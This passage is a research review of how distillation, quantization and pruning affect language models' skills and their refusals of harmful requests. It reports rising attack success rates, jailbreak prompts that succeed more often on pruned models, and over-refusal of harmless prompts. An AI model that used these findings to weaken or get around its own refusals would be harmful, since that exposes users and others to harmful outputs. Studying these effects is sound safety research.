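Training on harmless data can also weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger instruction-tuned models into smaller ones from the same families, using 15,000 harmless instructions. Students trained in the usual chat format got better at following instructions, but their attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data without a teacher, ASR was 22.5%, 13.3% and 31.9%, respectively. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from harmless fine-tuning itself,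 although distillation raised ASR further for Llama and Gemma.

Leaving out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's reduced the damage. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but their figures suggest that whether it matches the teacher's matters more. For Llama, the attack success rate was 39.8% when both teacher and student used the chat format and 29.8% when neither did, but only 11.4% and 13.4% when their formats differed. They do not report the teachers' own attack success rates, so these results can't show how much of a teacher's safety the students inherited.

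Adding refusals to the training data usually helps, but not always. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a safe teacher's refusals became easier to trick into harmful answers. Removing borderline refusals from the data reversed this in two of three students. All three also lost accuracy on school mathematics, and removing those refusals did not fix that. *SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with on-policy distillation. Its teacher refused nearly every request, but the student learned to refuse only the harmful ones.

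Further training can also make existing reasoning students safer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough for strong results, with reasoning accuracy intact. *COSMO-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to cut R1-Distill-Llama-70B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 21.8% to 0.5%, with most of its reasoning ability intact. Weak safety is therefore not an unavoidable result of distilling a reasoning model.

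The choice of teacher for this extra training can affect reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained R1-Distill on safety data from Qwen3-8B, which improved safety by 25.3% but reduced reasoning performance. It recommends having the student write its own safety data. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found that self-written data reduced the attack success rate only slightly, while data from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 worked far better and preserved more general ability. The papers may disagree because the outside teachers in *ThinkSafe* were about the same size as the student.

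## Which skills does low-bit quantization damage most?

A quantized model keeps its parent's weights but stores them less precisely, so its losses come from rounding. Most studies find almost no loss at 8 bits per weight and small losses at 4 bits on short English tasks. Losses are larger on hard problems that take many steps, searches through very long inputs, and tasks in other languages. They often rise steeply below 4 bits.

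### How rounding works

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps. With b bits there are 2^b levels, so the step size, or scale, is

s = (w_max − w_min)/(2^b − 1),

and each weight moves to the nearest level. Take the weights −0.30, −0.08, 0.06 and 0.40 at 3 bits. Their range is 0.70, which gives seven steps of 0.10. The computer stores the integers 0, 2, 4 and 7, which stand for −0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, so the two middle weights are off by 0.02 and 0.04. At 4 bits, both errors shrink to about 0.013. At 2 bits, 0.06 becomes 0.17.

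One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the whole group. If the last weight were 4.0, the 3-bit step would grow to 0.61, and 0.06 would round to 0.31. Developers limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 128 weights, a common size.

Round-to-nearest treats every weight as equally important. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used alternatives, are designed to preserve each layer's output. They run the model on a small sample of calibration text, often 128 passages, and record the inputs X that reach each layer. They then look for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's new output, XŴᵀ, close to its original output, XWᵀ.

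GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far. For example, if two inputs are almost always equal and rounding raises one's weight by 0.04, GPTQ can compensate by lowering the other's weight by 0.04. AWQ uses the calibration text to find the inputs that tend to be largest, since errors in their weights do the most harm. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. A factor of 2 halves the effect of the rounding error if the group's step size stays the same.

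*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest lowered the model's average score on six reasoning tests by 11.3 points, while GPTQ lowered it by 0.9 and AWQ raised it by 0.7. Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. HQQ, which needs no calibration text, lowered the average by only 1.8 points, so calibration isn't the only way to avoid most of the damage.

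### Why small errors matter more in long answers

If a solution takes 200 steps and any error ruins it, a model with a 0.5% error rate per step succeeds 0.995²⁰⁰ of the time, or 37%. If quantization raises the error rate to 1%, success falls to 13%. Over 20 steps, the same change lowers success only from 90% to 82%. A test made up of short problems can therefore miss damage that is serious on long ones.

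This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in real reasoning they are not. A model can notice a mistake and correct it, and one mistake can also make others more likely.

### Long inputs

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru et al., 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, under five quantization methods. The two 8-bit methods lowered average scores across all tasks by 0.2 and 0.8 points. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. NF4, which needs no calibration data, is a common default in popular software.

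The largest losses were on retrieval tests, in which the model has to find facts planted in a long text. Losses at 4 bits grew with the length of the input, averaging up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. They were also larger outside English. On long inputs, models quantized to 4 bits lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, while those quantized with NF4, a 4-bit method, lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with little online text.

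Llama 3.1 70B accounts for much of the NF4 result. It lost 59 points on the multilingual retrieval test, which alone lowers a five-model average by almost 12 points. Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how NF4 will affect a particular model.

Quantization hurt performance less on tasks with long answers than on tasks with long inputs. When the models wrote biographies, factual accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points at 4 bits, mostly because more replies contained no checkable facts. For Llama 70B, the share of such replies rose from 29% to 52% under NF4. But the answers were typically 250 to 650 tokens long, far shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write.

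Even 8-bit quantization sometimes causes large losses. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models remember of 20 novels and found that Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25% of its accuracy at 8 bits, more than at 4 bits. Mekala and colleagues found an 11.1-point drop for the same model when it had to check claims about whole books. Both studies used 8-bit GPTQ. The number of bits alone can't explain a larger loss at 8 bits than at 4, so the cause may be how GPTQ converted this model.

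Quantization could make long inputs harder for several reasons. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the rotary embeddings that represent each token's position. *LinQuant* (2026) quantizes models that carry a running summary of earlier text, and there too the gap between a quantized model and its original grew with context length and token position.

Developers can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens and grows with the input. Most low-bit cache methods get worse as the input grows, but *D-Quant* (2026) kept Qwen3-8B's average retrieval score at 86.5%, compared with 87.3% for the original, using 2.26 bits per value. So large losses on long inputs are avoidable, at least when only the cache is quantized. Refusals may not depend on input length in the same way, since *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026)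 found no systematic worsening with longer inputs.

### Languages other than English

In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits using GPTQ and English calibration text. For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose by a factor of 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic. Thomas summarizes the damage outside English as two to four times that in English, but the detailed figures range from about 1.2 times for Spanish to 3.2 times for Arabic.

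Accuracy on a translated version of MMLU seems to contradict this, because English lost at least as many points as Japanese or Korean. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy was retained, counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model and language | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 3-bit | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, English | 1.35 | 64.7% | 41.8% | 42% |
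| Qwen2.5-3B, Japanese | 3.04 | 52.1% | 30.7% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Korean | 3.49 | 50.0% | 28.1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 1.39 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Japanese | 2.79 | 41.6% | 30.4% | 33% |

The models scored lower in Japanese and Korean before quantization, so similar drops in points removed a larger share of their original scores. The damage was worse outside English by both retention and perplexity, although it was also severe in English.

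English calibration text probably explains part of the difference. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), calibration text in several languages consistently gave better results than English alone, for both GPTQ and AWQ. But in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) found larger losses in most other languages than in English even with NF4, which uses no calibration text. Across four Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with 2 or 4 billion parameters, accuracy on a multilingual exam fell by an average of 3.6 points in English and 7.4 in Swahili. Accuracy in Arabic fell by 11.4 points in the larger Gemma model but only 2.7 in the larger Qwen.

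Soualhi also compared translated questions about everyday physical situations with questions written directly in each language. The larger Qwen model lost 11.65 points on translated Swahili questions and 1.00 on native ones. Soualhi concludes that quantization breaks the link between Swahili and the model's English-based reasoning, but not its knowledge of Swahili. The evidence for this is thin because, judging by the scores, each set had only about 100 questions, so the model lost roughly 12 correct answers on the translated set and one on the native set. Its answers were also partly random because of the sampling settings. In Yoruba, the smaller Qwen model lost more on native questions (14 points) than on translated ones (8.7).

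In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) quantized Llama 3.3 70B using calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam, then tested it in English and Norwegian. The calibration language made no statistically significant difference, even in the most compressed versions.

This null result mainly concerns the choice of calibration text. Norwegian could still lose more than English under all three calibrations. Several differences in setup may also explain why Borgersen and Goodwin saw less damage than Thomas:

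- **Bit width.** Their method gives more bits to important weights, and their smallest file still averaged about 2.8 bits per weight. Thomas used 3 bits throughout, so the nominal bit width matters less here than how a method distributes the bits.
- **Model size.** A 70B model usually tolerates rounding better than a 3B model, though Llama 3.1 70B's collapse under NF4 shows that size is no guarantee.
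- **Language.** Norwegian uses the Latin script and is closely related to English. The languages with the least damage in Thomas's tests, French and Spanish, also use the Latin script.
- **Metric.** A model can become much less certain of the right answer and still choose it, so perplexity can show damage that a multiple-choice score misses. Borgersen and Goodwin cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which automated scores usually fell by less than 3%, while human ratings fell by 13.1%.

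Differences in bit width, model size and metric could each explain much of the disagreement. Testing one model family at several sizes, with the same method and languages, would show which matters most.

Thomas also tried to repair the damage without quantizing the model again, by adding a LoRA-style correction for each language. Each correction was trained on 256 passages in its language and had 0.12% as many parameters as the model. The corrections reversed about 70% to 80% of the increase in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, but on the translated exam they recovered an average of only 28% of the lost accuracy for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

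For Qwen in Korean, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 35.9%, and retention from 12% to 44%. Some of the missing knowledge was probably still in the quantized weights, because so few passages could hardly have taught the model 57 exam subjects. A correction shared by all languages recovered about as much perplexity on average as separate corrections for each language, which worked better for Arabic, Japanese and Korean but much worse for French.

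### Reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions before answering, so the step-by-step calculation predicts that quantization will lower their accuracy on hard problems. The results mostly fit this prediction. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit weights lowered the average scores of reasoning models made from DeepSeek-R1 only slightly across five tests, by 1.4 points at 1.5B and 0.8 at 32B. At 3 bits, the 1.5B model lost over 10 points and the 32B model lost about 3.

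Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues tested some of the same models in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). The table shows percentage accuracy before and after 3-bit GPTQ on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition-style problems (MATH-500) and the hardest competition problems (AIME).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 84.2 → 76.1 | 85.6 → 71.6 | 24.4 → 8.9 |
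| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 91.1 → 90.1 | 93.2 → 91.0 | 45.6 → 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 89.0 → 85.4 | 89.0 → 82.2 | 44.4 → 26.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 94.1 → 92.8 | 94.6 → 94.4 | 57.8 → 44.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.7 → 95.4 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 76.7 → 64.4 |

With 3-bit quantization, the 14B model lost nearly a quarter of its AIME score but almost nothing on GSM8K and MATH-500, so testing on only those two benchmarks would miss the damage. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found larger losses on harder mathematics and in smaller models.

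The quantization method can matter as much as the bit width. At 3 bits, the 1.5B model scored 47.0% on MATH-500 with AWQ and 71.6% with GPTQ. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text, which may explain part of the gap, but the 7B model scored about the same with both methods.

Reasoning also suffers more than short-answer tasks in the same model. Lian and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 26.8 points on reasoning tests and by 3.3 points on three general tests. Guessing earns more points on the general tests, which makes their loss look smaller. As a share of the score above chance, the loss is still only about 9% on the general tests, compared with at least 37% on reasoning.

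Even a large model can fail at 2 bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) quantized two Qwen3 models with GPTQ. In WinoGrande (last row), the model chooses which of two words fits a short sentence.

| Test | 32B, 16-bit | 32B, 2-bit | 8B, 16-bit | 8B, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 92.4% | 17.2% |
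| AIME 2026 | 70.0% | 16.7% | – | – |
| WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 52.4% |

Tasks that need long reasoning don't always suffer most. After subtracting the 50% that guessing would score, the 32B model retained 71% of its ability on WinoGrande, compared with 97% on GSM8K, which takes more steps. The model nearly always finished its reasoning on WinoGrande, so answers that never finish can't explain the loss. Easy arithmetic may survive because the right next token is usually much more likely than the alternatives, whereas small rounding errors can change a close choice between two words.

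### Right answers that the model abandons

Many failures in quantized reasoning models happen after the model has found the right answer. Lotfi and colleagues found that the original 1.5B model made 72 errors on MATH-500, including 19 where it reached the right answer and then abandoned it. With 3-bit AWQ, it made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. The increase in abandoned answers accounts for 62% of the additional errors. In some of these cases, the model may not have known the answer, since a long, wandering solution can pass through it by luck.

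The average solution grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Quantization changed the model's probabilities most at words such as "wait" and "but", and least at mathematical symbols. The changes were also largest where the original model was uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.92). This fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that rounding changes an answer more easily when the top two options are close. Errors therefore cluster at uncertain points, which the calculation based on equal, independent steps does not account for.

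Making 50 hesitation words less likely raised the quantized model's MATH-500 score from 47.0% to 61.2% without changing its weights, so at least some of the lost ability was still there. The reported gain is somewhat overstated, because Lotfi and colleagues report results for the best strength of this word penalty in each setup. The penalty also slightly improved the original model's average score.

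Longer reasoning can cancel the savings that motivate quantization. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote nearly four times as many reasoning tokens when quantized to 3 bits with AWQ. At 4 bits the increase was much smaller, but the model still took 292 seconds on one set of problems, compared with 285 for the original.

Alimaskina and colleagues detect when a 2-bit model starts repeating itself. If the model has already given an answer, they stop it and use that answer. Otherwise they run the full-precision model on the problem from the beginning. This raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%, but the full-precision model solved some of those problems, so the higher score doesn't measure what the 2-bit model can do alone.

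Training a model with simulated rounding can preserve or rebuild much more of its ability than rounding alone. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports 92.2% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on AIME for a version of Qwen3-8B stored in at most 2.6 bits per parameter. The extra training makes it a different kind of derivative from a model that is only rounded, but the result shows that a low-bit model can reason well.

### Training history

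Models of the same size can respond very differently to the same quantization. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found large differences across 76 quantized configurations at a fixed bit width. How developers trained the original models may partly explain this.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of saved versions of open models from different points in training. They measured quantization error as the relative increase in loss,

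error = (loss after quantization)/(loss before) − 1.

SmolLM3, a 3B model, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate was lowered. Its 4-bit quantization error rose early in training, stayed fairly steady for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, the 3-bit quantization error rose slowly while the learning rate declined gradually, then rose sharply during a final, steeper decline.

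Earlier studies attributed the rise in quantization error to the growing amount of training data. To separate the effect of data from that of the learning rate, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at different points. The models ended with similar quantization errors despite the tenfold difference in data. In models with 70 million parameters, the error did grow with the data, but more slowly than under the learning-rate schedule used in earlier work. Training data may therefore have some effect, but the learning rate explains much of the rise in error that earlier studies attributed to data.

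The proposed explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the final weights. Near a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount δ raises the loss by approximately

½ δᵀHδ,

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, curvature rose as the learning rate fell, so the same rounding error would do more harm. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they observed the two changes together without manipulating curvature separately.

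Later training stages also changed how well SmolLM3 tolerated 3-bit rounding. Training on long documents reduced the damage, a stage focused on reasoning increased it considerably, and instruction tuning and preference training then reduced it again. The released model, a weighted average of two versions from these stages, had a lower quantization error than either. For the larger OLMo 2 models, the average likewise had a lower error than any of the versions in it.

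Lowering the learning rate at the end of training improves the full-precision model, so developers can't simply skip that step. Averaging versions of the model saved during training may be a compromise. In the 160-million-parameter experiment, averaging versions trained at a constant learning rate gave a worse full-precision model than lowering the rate, but a better model after 3-bit quantization. For the original 1B OLMo model, the average of saved versions was better than the final model both before and after quantization.

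## What does pruning remove, and does compression damage refusal more than skill?

Which skills pruning damages first depends on the model and on the rule for choosing which weights to delete. In the most direct comparison, small pruned models lost nearly all of their skill at mathematics and function calling (writing correct requests to software tools), but kept 29% to 64% of their ability to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. After 4-bit quantization, refusal fell sharply in some small models and rose slightly in others.

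### How pruning chooses weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and ignores the inputs they multiply. Wanda, a widely used alternative, runs the model on a sample of text and gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ measures how large input j was across the sample. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights that feed each output. Suppose one output has four weights and the developer wants to remove two.

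| Weight | Size of its input | Wanda score | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Wanda |
| −0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Both |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | Magnitude pruning |

Wanda removes the largest weight, 0.5, and keeps the smallest, 0.1. That does less harm here because the smallest weight typically contributes 1.0 to the output and the largest only 0.5.

Both methods leave zeros scattered through the model, which save little time unless the software and hardware can skip them. Depth pruning removes whole layers, or blocks, so the model is smaller and faster on ordinary hardware. A common rule is to remove the blocks whose output is most similar to their input.

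### The order of damage

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured damage separately for mathematics, code, and answering questions that require combining several facts. For each skill, they computed the model's average loss per token on the reference answers to 64 problems. They defined damage as the increase in this loss after compression, in nats. An increase of 1 nat means that the model gives the reference tokens about 2.7 times less probability on average.

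The main panel had twelve public models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Muse and OLMo 3 series. The table shows the change in loss at density 0.7, where magnitude pruning kept 70% of the weights. A negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.83 | +1.47 | +0.24 |
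| Gemma 3 27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.68 | +0.77 | +2.89 |
| Muse 30B | +0.17 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| OLMo 3 32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The skills that pruning damaged most and least depended on the model series. Question answering suffered least in the original Qwen3 models at every density before the model collapsed, but it suffered most in the Gemma 3 models at the mildest pruning levels. The differences in Gemma 3 were small, though. At density 0.9, the 4B model's loss rose by 0.05 nats on question answering and 0.02 on mathematics, while the typical change across the panel at that density was 0.013. By density 0.7, question answering had become this model's least damaged skill. The evidence that question answering suffers most is much clearer for Gemma 4 31B, where it lost about four times as much as either other skill.

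Larger models did not always tolerate pruning better. Gemma 3 27B collapsed earlier than the 12B version, while OLMo 3 32B lost at most 0.63 nats on any skill with 70% of its weights removed. Cheng and colleagues did not identify which part of a model's design or training explains the difference.

The pruning method mattered as much as the model. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

| Density | Mathematics, magnitude | Mathematics, Wanda | Question answering, magnitude | Question answering, Wanda |
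|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | +0.83 | +0.04 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | +7.00 | +0.48 | +2.84 | −0.39 |
| 0.3 | +20.61 | +2.10 | +16.63 | −0.70 |

At density 0.3, the model's loss on mathematics rose by 20.6 nats under magnitude pruning and 2.1 under Wanda. Guessing evenly among Gemma 3's roughly 262,000 tokens would give a total loss of 12.5 nats, so the magnitude-pruned model did worse than random guessing. The comparison slightly favors Wanda because it left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) intact, while magnitude pruning applied one threshold to every weight matrix, including the embeddings.

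### What the laws predict

For mathematics and code, Cheng and colleagues propose the formula

ΔL = A × ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ,

where ΔL is the increase in loss, d is the density and A is the increase at density 0.7. They estimate A from the model's size, its amount of pretraining and its loss before pruning. In Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the exponent γ was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. Doubling the share of weights removed from 15% to 30% would therefore multiply the damage by about 13 in mathematics and 8 in code.

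The formula reduces the testing needed but doesn't eliminate it. When Cheng and colleagues fitted it with half the usual measurements, its error on mathematics and code was within 0.020 nats of the error of a more detailed method fitted with all of them. But the formula's coefficients have to be estimated again for each model family and pruning method, and its predictions outside the tested densities were off by 0.6 to 4.5 nats. Question answering followed no common curve. For models not used in the fitting, the median damage among earlier models often predicted theirs at least as well as the formula did.

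Damage from quantization again behaved more like a threshold effect. With round-to-nearest quantization, the loss jumped by several nats or more at 3 bits in 12 of 14 models.

A change in nats also doesn't show what a model will write, because it measures the probability of one reference answer, and a model may answer correctly in other words. Across seven pruned models, accuracy followed loss along roughly the same curve. However, four pruned versions of OLMo 3 32B had a lower loss on question answering than the original but gave no more exactly correct answers. Pruning might lower the loss by making a model less certain of its preferred wording, which leaves more probability for the reference. So the 0.79-nat improvement in Qwen3 4B is not evidence that pruning made it better at answering questions. The study did not measure refusal.

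### Whether the same weights still support a skill

A compressed model could keep a skill by relying on the same weights as before or on different ones. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, tested this for coding in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To estimate how much the loss depends on each weight, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of the loss and used the result as its score. The weights that scored in the top 0.5% for code but not for Wikipedia text formed the "capability region", which is scattered through the model.

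Setting the region's weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 62.8% to zero. Removing the same number of other weights of similar size lowered it only to 59.8%. Zeroing the region also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 81.5% to 18.0%, so the region is not exclusive to code.

Kum and colleagues then compressed the models with three kinds of 4-bit quantization and three kinds of 30% pruning, and compared fully fine-tuned models with LoRA versions trained on the same data. Zeroing the weights identified in the original model reduced coding performance to zero or nearly zero in all 21 comparisons. Yet when they repeated the search in the modified model, they typically found only about 60% of the same weights (range 22% to 73%). When they repeated it in an unchanged model with different sample texts, they found at least 92.7%. The weights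 found in both searches usually mattered most.

Coding therefore seems to rely on largely the same region of the model after mild compression, even when a new search ranks the weights differently. Kum and colleagues excluded models that could no longer code after compression, so their experiment can't show what happens to that region when pruning destroys the skill.

### Refusal and skill in the same pruned models

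Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, ran the best test of whether pruning removes refusal before skill. They removed blocks from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested refusal and five other abilities.

Their refusal test has a clear floor, which most safety tests lack. It uses 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that may look suspicious. The score averages how often the model refuses the harmful prompts and how often it answers the harmless ones. The floor is 50%, because a model that refuses everything gets that score, as does one that refuses nothing. The table shows the percentage of the above-floor score retained on each test.

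| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Mathematics | Instruction following | Knowledge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0 | 7 | 43 | −5 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 37 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 | 6 | 33 | 68 | 29 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 4 | 2 | 66 | 9 | 64 |

Refusal declined far less than mathematics and function calling in all four models, and about as much as instruction following. The knowledge figures for Llama and OLMo mean little, because even the original models scored only 7 and 11 points above chance.

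The share of harmful prompts the models refused fell from between 66% and 97% to between 29% and 51%, but this result alone may overstate the loss of safety. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of 27 stock phrases near the start, so nonsense counted as an answer, and they did not check whether the answers were harmful. A model that can no longer solve school mathematics or write a valid function call may also be of little help with a harmful request. The tests also differ in difficulty, since a function call must be exactly right, while a refusal needs only a stock phrase.

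*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by separating real refusals from incoherent replies. In a model that handles images and text, refusal changed sharply when Wanda pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights. Four-bit quantization preserved refusal better, and only 1.9% of the quantized model's replies were incoherent.

Dhoka and colleagues also tried to repair their models by briefly fine-tuning them on answers from the unpruned parent. The training data covered general instructions and all the tested skills except knowledge. After one million tokens, split evenly among these types of data, the refusal score returned to at least 96% of the parent's score (without subtracting the floor). Function calling recovered to between 54% and 97%, but mathematics only to between 15% and 38%. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics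 reached 29% to 58%.

The combined refusal score can stay almost the same when a model's behavior changes greatly. The original Qwen2.5 model refused 97% of harmful prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After repair with a data mixture that contained no safety examples, it refused 50% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The combined score was still 99% of the original because the drop in unnecessary refusals offset the drop in necessary ones. Someone who cares mainly about harmful requests would consider the repaired model much less safe.

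### The refusal direction

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Junyuan Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that quantized models were more trustworthy than pruned ones. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) also cites it for evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) proposed an explanation in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to refusing. They then measured how much compression changed this direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The pruned models below had lost half of their weights. The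 last column gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Model and method | Similarity to the parent's direction | Not refused, parent → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude | 0.337 | 16% → 60% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with refusals as sample text | 0.351 | 16% → 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with general instructions | 0.539 | 16% → 17% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with refusals as sample text | 0.732 | 1% → 1% |
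| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with general instructions | 0.902 | 1% → 4% |
| Both models, two quantization methods | 0.990–0.996 | Not reported |

Chhabra and Khalili found that pruning shifted the refusal direction, while quantization barely changed it. They conclude that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones, but their results only weakly support that explanation. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning and one version of Wanda shifted the direction by almost the same amount, yet only magnitude pruning greatly reduced refusal on ordinary harmful prompts. Prompts designed to get around refusals did work somewhat more often on most of the Wanda models.

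Some of the shift may also come from the method. Chhabra and Khalili chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best in each model, so they often compared directions from different layers or positions. Among the pruned models, only the Llama 3 model with a similarity of 0.902 had the same layer and position as before pruning.

Protecting the weights involved in refusal may reduce the damage from pruning, but the evidence is mixed. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama 2 7B chat failed to refuse 35.3% of the time after ordinary pruning at a ratio of 0.3, compared with 21.6% when the method protected parts linked to refusal. In the vision-language study, at 50% pruning, removing the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal had no more effect than removing random ones, so refusal may be spread widely through that model.

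### Quantized models that refuse less, or more

An unchanged refusal direction does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In every AWQ and GPTQ version tested, the refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97. Yet 7 of 11 such versions, all at 4 bits, refused 12 to 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests while their text quality stayed stable or improved. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this did not distinguish the versions with hidden safety losses from the rest.

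Kadadekar judged quality by BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text. A model can write similar text and still get more answers wrong, so these results are not strong evidence that models keep their capability but lose their safety. Kadadekar also ran two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, but did not use them to decide whether quality had held up.

A difference in how the software formatted prompts could have contributed to the size of these drops, since chat formatting alone can change refusal rates considerably. Models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, ran in different software from the others. A common 4-bit GGUF setting changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, compared with up to 56.8 points for AWQ when the same judge scored the replies. In Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ cut refusal by 68 points and raised BERTScore by 8.5,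 which is odd for a method that only rounds weights.

Other models refuse slightly more after quantization. Prosvirnin and colleagues sent 313 harmful prompts to three Qwen3 models and found that 4-bit NF4 raised refusal by 2.0 points at 1.7B, 2.2 at 4B and 3.5 at 8B. The models also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts, so they did not simply become more cautious. Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. The largest increase amounts to 11 prompts, so chance could explain much of it, and the study has no skill scores for comparison. In the smallest model, danger recognition got worse on the study's internal measure even though refusal rose.

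Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports that, across all its models, the refusal rate on 250 safe prompts was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. No model's rate changed significantly at 8 bits.

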